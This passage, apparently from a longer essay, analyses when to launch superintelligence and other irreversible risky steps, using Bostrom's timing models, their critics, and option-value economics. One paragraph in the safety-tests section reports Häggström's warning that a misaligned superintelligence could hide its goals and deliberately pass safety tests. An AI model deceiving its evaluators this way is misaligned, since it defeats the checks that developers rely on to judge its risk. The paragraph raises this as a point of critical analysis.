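A third option, besides launching now and never launching, is to wait. A patient can likewise postpone an operation in the hope that surgeons will make it safer, though she may die in the meantime. Bostrom calculates when to launch, assuming that research steadily lowers the transition risk.

The following rule is a simplification of his model. Suppose that life after a successful launch would be so much longer or better that the years before it hardly count. A person should then simply maximise her chance of living to see a launch that works. Let *h* be the background hazard, and let the transition risk *P* fall at a proportional rate *k* per year. If she waits a little longer, she loses *h*(1 − *P*) per year of waiting, because she may die before a launch that would have succeeded. She gains *kP* per year, because the launch becomes less likely to fail.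 Waiting pays as long as

$$kP>h(1-P),\quad\text{that is, as long as}\quad P>\frac{h}{h+k}$$

A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a hazard of 2.5 per cent a year. If the transition risk falls at 10 per cent a year, she should wait until it reaches 2.5/(2.5 + 10), or 20 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, that takes about nine years:

| Years of waiting | Chance of being alive at launch | Chance that the launch works | Chance of both |
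|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 20 | 61% | 93% | 57% |
| 40 | 37% | 99% | 36% |

Someone who waits 40 years for a nearly safe launch has a worse chance of benefiting than someone who launches immediately at even odds.

Bostrom's own formula also counts the years before the launch and gives nearly the same answer, as the table of waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows:

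| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. That looks like a slip, because Bostrom's formula gives about 31.)

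Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If research progresses quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely progresses, people die waiting for little added safety. In the top row, launching immediately is best even at a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone, because the model assumes that the risk will never fall and that the only alternative is 40 more years of life.

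The model's answers are much more stable when the risk falls quickly. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years in the basic model. Adding a 3 per cent discount rate raises it to 11.3 years, assuming that later life is also twice as good lowers it to 6.7, and adding diminishing returns raises it to 8.4. If the risk falls by only 0.1 per cent a year, the same four models give an immediate launch, a wait of 142 years, an immediate launch and a wait of 1.9 years. When safety research is barely working, the model gives almost no guidance, because small changes in how people value their future switch the answer between launching immediately and waiting more than a century.

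Under this rule, people who agree about the danger would still disagree about the launch date. With *k* at 10 per cent and a starting risk of 50 per cent, someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch, while someone with a 1 per cent chance should want to wait about 17 years, until the risk has fallen to 9 per cent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally favour an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks younger people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels this out. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commentary on the paper, adds that Western politicians tend to be old and so have an extra incentive to rush.

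The background hazard can also be a threat to humanity as a whole, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war. Binder (2021) had earlier applied similar reasoning to such threats in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and he worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. The rule explains the difference, since a person's own chance of dying in a given year is much higher than most estimates of humanity's.

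### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. At present researchers can study only the forerunners of AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people). Once they have built an AGI but not yet deployed it, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

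In one version of his model, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months after AGI becomes available, at 25 per cent for the next year, at 5 per cent for five years, and at 2 per cent from then on. Before AGI it falls by 5 per cent a year. With discounting, better later life and diminishing returns all included, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these pauses between having AGI and deploying it:

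| When AGI becomes available | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The figures of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur because they are when progress in reducing the risk slows. Under the simplified rule, waiting is worthwhile at any risk above 8 per cent while the risk is falling by 25 per cent a year, but only above 33 per cent once it is falling by 5 per cent a year. If the risk is between 8 and 33 per cent when the faster progress ends, the best time to launch is then.

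Most of the useful safety work happens after AGI arrives, so in many of Bostrom's scenarios developers should try to get there sooner and then pause before launch. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that the starting risk is 50 per cent and that AGI would normally arrive in five years. If developers keep to the normal pace and then pause for 1.3 years, the launch carries a risk of about 20 per cent. If they could reach AGI immediately and then pause for the same time, the risk would be about 26 per cent. They would add six percentage points of risk and save five years, in which about 12 per cent of people would otherwise die.

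The advice is good only if the ship really does slow down. In the same example, a person's chance of living to see a successful launch depends on whether the pause happens:

| | Pause happens | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Developers rush to AGI | 72% | 50% |
| AGI arrives in five years | 68% | 54% |

Rushing gains three or four percentage points if the pause happens and loses about four if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a pause is above about 55 per cent. That is hard to achieve in a race between companies, and rushing could easily make a pause less likely. The burst of safety progress is also an assumption, since nobody has measured how quickly researchers could make a real AGI safer.

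### Safety tests

A pause can also reveal how dangerous a system is. In Bostrom's most elaborate model, nobody knows the risk when AGI first becomes available. It is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers test the system whenever their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that the system fails a test equals its current chance of causing a catastrophe.

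Before the first test, the average risk over the seven possibilities is 40 per cent. A pass lowers that estimate to about 24 per cent, and a fail raises it to about 64 per cent. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. Bostrom finds that this does better than any launch date fixed in advance. He admits that such tests can usually separate a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

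His model doesn't allow for a dangerous system that passes safety tests on purpose. The mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably understand its situation and might hide those goals from its developers. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says evidence of such awareness is already beginning to appear in present systems. If a dangerous system can recognise a test, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety than the model assumes, and a run of passes could lead developers to launch that system sooner.

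### Pauses in practice

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody can simply choose the launch date. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. Developers may move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while AI development stands still, making progress more explosive when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and enforcing it could push governments toward totalitarianism.

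He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. That is shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his model. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

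In his essay, Häggström worries that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to press ahead at full speed. Amodei's own essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes many ways AI could go terribly wrong, but according to Häggström, Amodei still insists that pushing forward is the only way to go.

An industry-wide slowdown would conflict with Bostrom's advice if it came well before AGI and the risk was moderate, because people would die during each year of delay while safety improved little. The conflict is much smaller if the risk is high. In the five-year scenario, Bostrom's model stops favouring a rush to AGI once the starting risk is 80 per cent. Coordination is also easier to defend than delay by Bostrom's own reasoning, because companies that learn to slow down together now are more likely to manage the brief pause his plan requires, which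 would be hard to arrange at the last minute.

### Objections to the calculation

Many readers of the paper could not accept the break-even figure of 97 per cent. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk in his formula can also stand for the expected share of the population a launch would kill. One reader pointed out that the formula would then justify killing 97 per cent of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years.

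Bostrom replied that the formula shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. He built the later models because the simple one leaves out diminishing returns and who gets the benefits. He also said there may be reasons to object to a deliberate killing lottery that do not apply to allowing technology to advance, even if both have the same expected results.

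This answers the 97 per cent figure but not the objection. Bostrom's model includes diminishing returns, and with a starting risk of 50 per cent and yearly progress of 10 per cent, the best time to launch is still when the risk is 21 per cent. If progress is only 1 per cent a year, it is when the risk is 48 per cent. Hardly anyone would approve of killing a fifth of humanity to benefit the rest, and a one in five chance of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths. Bostrom pointed out that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and the lottery's outcomes are very unequal. That is true, but the outcome of a failed launch is equal only because everyone dies.

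In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. The commentary on the paper calls this one of its main weaknesses, since a superintelligence could trap people in conditions worse than death, such as a permanent dictatorship. If such an outcome is added to the simple formula and is as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, each percentage point of its probability lowers the acceptable risk of extinction by two percentage points. A 20 per cent chance would lower the break-even figure from 97 to 57 per cent.

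Häggström's main objection is that people do not want what the model assumes they want. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, let alone 20 or 95 per cent, for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that most people would think the question mad. He considers it paternalism to reply that people are confused about their own interests, and he is unwilling to impose a gamble of this size on those grounds. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

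Quick answers to strange questions are weak evidence of what people would choose after careful thought. But some of Bostrom's own evidence supports Häggström. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study does show, as he argues, that old people still value their lives. But it also implies that those patients considered a year in excellent health at most about 9 per cent better than a year in their present state. In his main models, life becomes twice as good. Wealth and new abilities might make up the difference, but the study gives little reason to think that the old and sick would risk death for a better life. They might risk it for many more years of life, but the researchers did not ask about that.

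Other critics say that Bostrom leaves out safer ways to live longer, though he does consider one. If medicine were about to cut age-related mortality by 90 per cent within five years, people could wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence and run less risk of dying in that time than they now run in ten years. But he treats this as a variation on the main model and does not estimate how likely it is. When readers raised the point, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it has been slow so far. The likelihood matters because his argument depends on the claim that everyone will otherwise die after a normal lifespan, so the prospect of a safer way to extend life is a reason for more caution about building superintelligence soon.

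The paper also leaves out future people. Bostrom told readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but studies it because it may be one part of a more plausible view. Häggström finds this evasive, because a philosopher is responsible for which calculation he publishes first, and policymakers may take the result as advice. Bostrom can legitimately work out what a moral view implies without accepting it, but he states his conclusion about surgery and Russian roulette without saying that it depends on this view. The conclusion holds only if the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of the eight billion people now alive.

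## What changes when future generations count?

On the impersonal view, extinction means the loss of every later generation as well as the present one, and the loss from delay is very small by comparison. Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delay in *Astronomical Waste*, more than twenty years before his paper on when to launch superintelligence. He imagined that humanity would eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star can support ten billion people, every second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives. If the people are computer simulations running on the energy of those stars, the figure is about 10²⁹.

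These numbers look like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody can realistically change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, one percentage point of extinction risk costs as much as a delay of ten million years. He therefore told utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". (An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.)

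The argument holds only if the distant future counts almost fully. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the one Bostrom uses most in his later paper, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about four months. He also recognized in 2003 that speed matters far more on the person-affecting view.

### Waiting on behalf of civilisation

The timing rule for launching superintelligence needs one change on the impersonal view. Waiting is still better as long as the transition risk is above *h*/(*h* + *k*), where *k* is the rate at which that risk falls. But *h* is now the yearly chance that everyone dies, rather than the yearly chance that one person dies, because younger people replace those who die of old age. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar result for a family line. If births exactly replace deaths, the family's only reason to discount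 the future is the risk of human extinction.

Suppose that the hazard to civilisation is 0.1 per cent a year and the transition risk falls at 10 per cent a year. The best time to launch is then when the risk reaches 0.1/(0.1 + 10), or about 1 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, that takes 39 years, compared with nine for a person who has 40 years left to live:

| | Launch after 9 years | Launch after 39 years |
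|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch | 64% | 37% |
| Chance that civilisation does | 79% | 95% |

The longer wait raises civilisation's chances by 16 percentage points and lowers the average living person's by 27. More safety research would shorten both waits, but the two dates would still differ.

Binder's model of AI deployment works the same way. He noticed that if the background hazard never falls below some minimum above zero, people should eventually launch the system however dangerous it is, because a civilisation that always faces such a hazard will certainly end sooner or later. They should delay the launch only until safety research is making too little progress to justify another year of exposure to that hazard.

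A government that cares mostly about its own survival, and sees a 1 per cent chance of its own destruction each year, would launch once the transition risk fell to 9 per cent, although humanity would do better if it waited for 1 per cent. Binder warned that safety research could then increase the danger to everyone. If somebody publishes a technique that cuts the risk from 20 to 8 per cent, that government will want to launch immediately. In the model, though, it would have launched anyway about eight years later, at 9 per cent, so the technique does harm only if other countries would have used those eight years to stop the launch or make it much safer.

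### When civilisation itself is in danger

A low background hazard makes the impersonal view very cautious, but a high one can make it favour a drastic step. Suppose that civilisation faces a hazard of 1 per cent a year, and that some intervention would cut this to 0.1 per cent but has a 30 per cent chance of ending civilisation at once. These are the chances that civilisation survives:

| After | Without the intervention | With it |
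|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 69% |
| 40 years | 67% | 67% |
| 100 years | 37% | 63% |
| 500 years | 0.7% | 42% |

The intervention looks like a mistake for the first four decades and pays off after that. Over a century, it would be worth making at any transition risk below about 60 per cent. If the hazard were only 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century without intervention, and it would make no sense to take a 30 per cent risk.

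But the intervention has to remove most of the danger. If it only cut the hazard from 1 to 0.7 per cent, the chance of surviving the century would be 35 per cent, slightly worse than doing nothing.

Even in the bad case, waiting may be better than acting immediately. If research lowers the transition risk by 10 per cent a year, people should wait about thirteen years, until the risk has fallen from 30 to roughly 8 per cent. Civilisation then has a 74 per cent chance of surviving the century, compared with 63 per cent if people act immediately. A dangerous baseline is a reason to intervene eventually and shortens the wait, but safety research is still worthwhile.

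A hazard of 1 per cent a year is also much higher than most published estimates. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) uses figures from the philosopher Toby Ord to estimate that causes other than AI have about a 0.08 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. Anyone who recommends a 30 per cent gamble on behalf of future generations therefore has to show that the world is more than ten times as dangerous as this estimate implies, or that the safer options will disappear.

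### Does more danger make the future less worth saving?

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people who think the risk of extinction is high should care less about small reductions in it. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, describes the simple model behind this surprising claim. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*. This century's risk of extinction is *d*, and every later century's is *r*. The expected value of the future is then

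$$V=\frac{1-d}{r}\,v$$

because a civilisation that gets through this century can expect to last 1/*r* centuries, counting this one. With a risk of 20 per cent in every century, close to what experts at an Oxford conference estimated for this one, the future is worth only four centuries. Protecting it for one century does little if it will probably end soon afterwards:

| Risk per century | Value of the future | If people halve this century's risk | If they halve the risk for good |
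|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4*v* | 4.5*v* | 9*v* |
| 2% | 49*v* | 49.5*v* | 99*v* |

Halving this century's risk adds half a century of value in both rows, although it removes ten percentage points of risk in the first and only one in the second. Even eliminating this century's risk would add no more than one century of value, which is a great deal but far less than Bostrom's ten million years.

Growiec and Prettner model a similar effect on incentives, in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so gives them less reason to invest in preventing it. They think this may help explain why governments spend so little on reducing the risk of pandemics and other catastrophes.

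Thorstad's argument implies that a bad baseline weakens the case for temporary protection but strengthens the case for a gamble that would permanently reduce the danger. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century and an intervention would cut it to 1 per cent for good. Success makes the future worth 99 centuries instead of four, so the intervention is worth making at any transition risk below 96 per cent. If it would only halve the risk for good, the limit is 56 per cent. If it would protect humanity for this century alone, the limit is 20 per cent, the same as the risk it removes. This is the same life-expectancy calculation as in Bostrom's superintelligence paper, applied to civilisation instead of a person.

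Thorstad doubts that anyone can offer such a cure. He argues that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if humanity is in a "time of perils", a fairly short dangerous period followed by a very long safe one. According to Harris, he examines three reasons to expect this and finds none convincing:

- Humanity may become wiser, but Thorstad thinks neither better coordination nor more patient governments would bring the risk below 1 per cent a century.
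- Richer societies may spend more on safety, but the worst risks seem to come from new technology, and more spending may not be enough to control it.
- People may settle other planets, but that would be little protection against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

Thorstad leaves out a fourth reason, that advanced AI might manage the other risks, and says in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. Several readers of the summary objected, because this is the main reason many people believe in a time of perils. One argued that a civilisation with mature technology could build defences against every known threat and would no longer face surprises from new inventions. Another called it wishful thinking to expect AI to reduce all such risks to almost nothing forever. Thorstad was entitled to limit his paper, but the omission matters a great deal for superintelligence, because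 its defenders can accept his whole model and still favour a large gamble if they can show that the danger would be over afterwards.

### Would a pause in science help?

Some choices about dangerous technology concern its pace rather than a single leap. Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for a year. He assumes that in about 2038, advances in biology will let many more people engineer deadly viruses. A pause would delay this by a year, so everyone would spend one less year in danger.

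A pause would forgo a year of discoveries. Clancy estimates that it would leave incomes about 0.25 per cent lower from then on and set back progress in health by roughly seven months. A new virus would spread in weeks or months, but he assumes that the benefits of research take 74 years to reach the average person, made up of 20 years for scientists and companies to turn the research into technology and 54 for that technology to spread around the world.

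Leaving extinction aside, he finds that science is worth continuing unless the new viruses would kill more than about 0.13 per cent of people every year. Covid-19 killed about 0.1 per cent in 2021. His forecasts come from a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated specialists. He interprets the superforecasters' answers as implying extra deaths of 0.002 per cent of people a year, and the biosecurity specialists' answers as implying 0.04 per cent. Both figures are well below the break-even level, so a pause would do more harm than good.

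Extinction changes the result, because Clancy then has to put a value on the long-run future. He measures it in years of the present world population's welfare:

| Forecasters | Yearly risk of extinction from engineered viruses | Value of the future above which a pause is better |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 to 91,000 years |
| Biosecurity specialists | 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 472 years |

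The ranges come from two models of how science affects health and population. If humanity faces Thorstad's 20 per cent risk in every century, its future is worth about 400 years. Continuing science is then the better choice on the superforecasters' figures, while on the specialists' figures it is close to break-even or worse than a pause. Someone who gives even a tiny chance to Bostrom's future among the stars should prefer the pause on either forecast because, as Clancy points out, a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be worth more than a million years.

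Clancy opposes slowing science down. He trusts the superforecasters more, partly because the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers also tended to give lower risks. He adds that the pause may come too late, since scientists may already have published the dangerous knowledge, in which case stopping research would only sacrifice its benefits. Faster science might also produce vaccines and other defences sooner and so shorten the dangerous period. Combining these doubts, he estimates about a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

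Clancy declines to multiply that 6 per cent by the size of the loss, because he distrusts models so far outside historical experience. If we do multiply them, and assume that science has no effect on extinction risk in the other cases, his preferred health model implies that a pause is better once the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years. Most people who give future generations full weight would value it more than that. Clancy's distrust of the model is reasonable, but his opposition to a pause depends on it as much as on the low probability.

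### Are all surviving futures about equally good?

The calculations so far have mostly treated survival as the only thing that matters. Bostrom has proposed a similar rule of thumb, Maxipok, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule fits a world in which almost every future is either close to the best possible or nearly worthless. Success is then all-or-nothing, as it was for the losing teams and hungry birds that could benefit from a wider spread of outcomes.

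Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, reject this picture in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They split the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the subscript *b* for the baseline and *x* for the action. The gain from the action is

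$$(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

The first term is the value of making survival more likely, and the second is the value of changing how good the surviving futures are. Maxipok leaves out the second term.

The main example is whether to form a powerful world government. In this example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century, and the government would remove that risk. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and give the state more control over people's lives, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, removing the risk adds 1, while the loss of diversity and the greater state control subtract 5. Under Maxipok, forming the government is still the right choice because it lowers the chance of extinction.

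A defender of Maxipok can reply that any decent civilisation will improve until it is close to ideal, so the 5 per cent loss would not last. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a strong counterexample, an immortal dictator with permanent control over the world. He might never learn what is morally right, might learn it and not care, or might avoid learning it in case the knowledge changed what he wanted. People with more resources than they need might spend the surplus on good causes, or on building ever more temples to their god.

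Another defence of Maxipok is that value has a ceiling. Suppose that a hundred billion people live in freedom, peace and great happiness. It is hard to imagine a future so good that they should accept a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction for a chance of reaching it. If their society is near the ceiling, many surviving futures could be about equally good. Forethought's researchers concede that the idea is intuitive but do not think it justifies Maxipok. A low ceiling would make many good futures similar in value, but the dictator's world would still be worse than those futures.

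Maxipok is a better guide when the baseline is very dangerous. In the world-government example, making the surviving futures just over 1 per cent less valuable is enough to cancel the benefit. If having a long future depends only on surviving the century, the intervention that raises civilisation's chance of doing so from 37 to 63 per cent is worthwhile unless it makes that future more than about 42 per cent worse. But someone who looks only at the survival figures could still miss a loss that large.

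### Could caution favour extinction?

Risk aversion matters when some futures in which humanity survives are worse than extinction. If survival and extinction were the only possible outcomes, it would make no difference, because everyone who wants humanity to survive would choose the better odds. Longtermists believe that improving the long-term future is among the most urgent things people can do. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that if they are risk-averse, the possibility of these worse futures may commit them to hastening extinction.

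Pettigrew considers a donor who can give her money to a fund that makes extinction less likely, give it to one that works towards a peaceful end for humanity, or keep it. Either donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and scales the chances of all the other futures up or down together. He assumes that a billion years of misery would be exactly as bad as a billion years of happiness would be good, but a hundred times less likely. An ordinary expected-value calculation then favours preventing extinction.

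The result can reverse if the donor follows a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes. The theory does this with a function *R* that transforms probabilities. The best outcome gets the weight *R*(*p*), where *p* is its probability, and the worst gets 1 − *R*(1 − *s*), where *s* is its probability. Pettigrew uses *R*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, which he considers moderately cautious. A birdwatcher with this attitude would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none about as much as seeing 35 for certain. It has a dramatic effect on very small probabilities:

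| Future | Probability | Weight after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| A billion miserable years | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the donor should prefer to make both less likely by hastening extinction. Pettigrew suggests that this may apply even to donors who don't mind risk themselves. He thinks a mountaineer choosing a route for companions roped to her should give extra weight to those most afraid of falling. Most people are risk-averse, so someone choosing for all of humanity should perhaps be cautious too.

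The main reply is that this conclusion discredits Buchak's theory. The theory is attractive because it seems to allow for ordinary caution, but hardly any cautious person would want to end the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of lasting misery when a wonderful future was a hundred times more likely. Pettigrew acknowledges that many readers will take the result as a reason to reject one of his assumptions, such as the longtermist's way of adding up well-being, and he does not say which one should go. A defender of Buchak can respond that ordinary expected value also leads to strange choices when there are tiny chances of enormous futures, so strangeness alone does not show which theory is wrong.

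Pettigrew's numbers are also easier to dispute than his theory. He shows that the result holds under large changes in the probability of extinction, but it depends heavily on how unlikely he assumes the long happy future to be. If that future is still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but its probability is above about 1 in 10,000, the same cautious donor should pay to prevent extinction. A more cautious donor, with an exponent of 2 instead of 1.5, should do so if the probability is above about 1 in 100.

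## Why does it matter whether a loss can be undone?

If inoculation had proved deadly, Boston could have stopped it after a few dozen deaths, but a city that clears an old forest to build a road can't get the forest back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Both concluded that when we expect to know more later, it can be right to put off an irreversible step even if it looks worthwhile on average.

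### What waiting is worth

Suppose an irreversible step is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8, compared with a baseline of zero. Taking it now is worth 1 on average. If people can instead wait one period, losing *c* by the delay, and find out which outcome is coming, they will take the step only if it gains 10. Since the step gains 10 half the time, waiting is worth 5 − *c* on average, which is better than acting now if *c* is below 4.

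That 4 is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, treats it as the difference between choosing after the uncertainty has cleared and choosing before. If *B* is the net benefit of the step and *E* means an average, then

$$\text{option value}=E[\max(B,0)]-\max(E[B],0)$$

which in the example is 5 − 1. It can never be negative, because the maximum is a convex function and Jensen's inequality applies to it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have ignored it by putting the average in place of the uncertain benefit.

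The result doesn't depend on disliking risk, because every figure in it is a plain average. The original proofs cover both all-or-nothing choices like this one and choices whose benefits rise in a straight line. Later economists found exceptions when people can choose how much to invest. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance.

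Multiplying the chance of the bad outcome by its size (half of 8) gives the same 4 more quickly. Only the bad outcome matters because people who wait still get the good one. If the possible gain were 1,000 instead of 10, acting now would be worth 496, but waiting would still be better if it lost less than 4. This is a problem for arguments that we should hurry because success would be so valuable. The usual reply is that waiting also delays the success. If a period's delay destroys 1 per cent of a gain of 1,000, waiting loses 5 on average, more than the 4 it saves, so acting now is better.

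A bad status quo works in the same way, by raising *c*. Suppose people lose 2 a year under the baseline, and the step has an even chance of ending that loss. Each year of delay then loses them 1 on average, so it is worth waiting three years for an answer but not five. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) states the rule for investors, who should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the information they expect to gain by waiting is worth.

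Better information rarely settles everything. If the news is right only some of the time, the case for waiting weakens quickly:

| How often the news is right | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 − *c* | 4 |
| 80% | 3.2 − *c* | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.4 − *c* | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1 − *c* | 0 |

In the bottom row the news is no better than a coin toss. People will take the step whatever they hear, and all they have done is pay for the delay. In fact the news is useless at anything below about 56 per cent, because a warning that unreliable should not change anyone's mind. Someone who proposes a delay therefore ought to be able to say what people will learn during it and which answer would make them call the project off. (In Bostrom's main timing model, waiting helped for a different reason, which was that research made the launch safer. Here the step stays as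 dangerous as it was.)

More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the possible outcomes are +20 and −18, the average is still 1, but waiting is now worth 10 − *c*, which is better than acting now whenever *c* is below 9. So a wide spread of outcomes is by itself a reason to wait, provided people can find out more before committing.

### Trying it and seeing

All of this assumes that nobody can undo a failure. Suppose instead that people can, and that the total loss from trying and undoing is *u* instead of 8. Acting now is then worth 5 − *u*/2, which is better than waiting whenever *u* is less than twice *c*. If *u* is zero, there is no reason to wait. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* makes the general point that uncertainty does not affect the timing of a fully reversible investment.

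The assumption that we learn something by waiting is just as important. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher had in mind "independent learning", in which the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. This is plausible for a forest, which botanists can study while it stands, but less so for a technology that nobody has used. If nobody tries a treatment for twenty years, we may learn very little about what it does to patients.

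The obvious answer is a pilot, a trial too small to do much harm. In the running example, suppose that waiting alone reveals nothing, while a pilot costing *p* would reveal the outcome. The pilot is then worth 5 − *c* − *p*, so it is better than full commitment when *c* + *p* < 4.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), who works at a venture capital firm, models a company that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. Tewari finds that greater uncertainty about how good future AI will be, with the average expectation unchanged, raises the value of waiting and of piloting but doesn't change the value of deploying immediately. A company that waits or pilots can walk away if the technology disappoints, so it benefits from good surprises without suffering equally from bad ones. The pilot in the running example provides information, whereas Tewari's gives the company skills. Even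 when uncertainty is high, Tewari's pilot is better than waiting only if those skills are worth more than the pilot costs.

Tewari also finds that faster progress can be a reason to commit later, because a system installed today may capture only part of the improvement to come. The model assumes a risk-neutral firm with no competitors. The second assumption matters a good deal, because a firm loses more by waiting if a rival moves first.

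A pilot has this kind of value only if its possible loss is limited and the people running it are able and willing to stop. A drug trial on fifty volunteers usually meets both conditions. A release of organisms that spread by themselves may not meet the first, so gene drives are hard to test in stages.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

In the redwood example, only one of the two choices is irreversible, but often both are. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) considers a policy to end some form of pollution. If society adopts the policy and the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless, the money spent is gone for good, which is a reason to wait. But if society waits and the pollution turns out to be harmful, the extra pollutant stays in the air or water for years, which is a reason to act now.

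In Pindyck's main example, the policy costs $2 billion and stops emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it remains, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis finds benefits of $2.5 billion and recommends acting immediately. But in ten years people will learn whether the true damage is lower or higher than $20, with equal odds. They could wait and adopt the policy only if it is higher:

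| Pollutant decays by | Damage per ton, once known | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | $10 or $30 | Waiting, by $87 million |
| 1% a year | $10 or $30 | Acting now, by $162 million |
| 2% a year | $0 or $40 | Waiting, by $506 million |
| 1% a year | $0 or $40 | Waiting, by $341 million |

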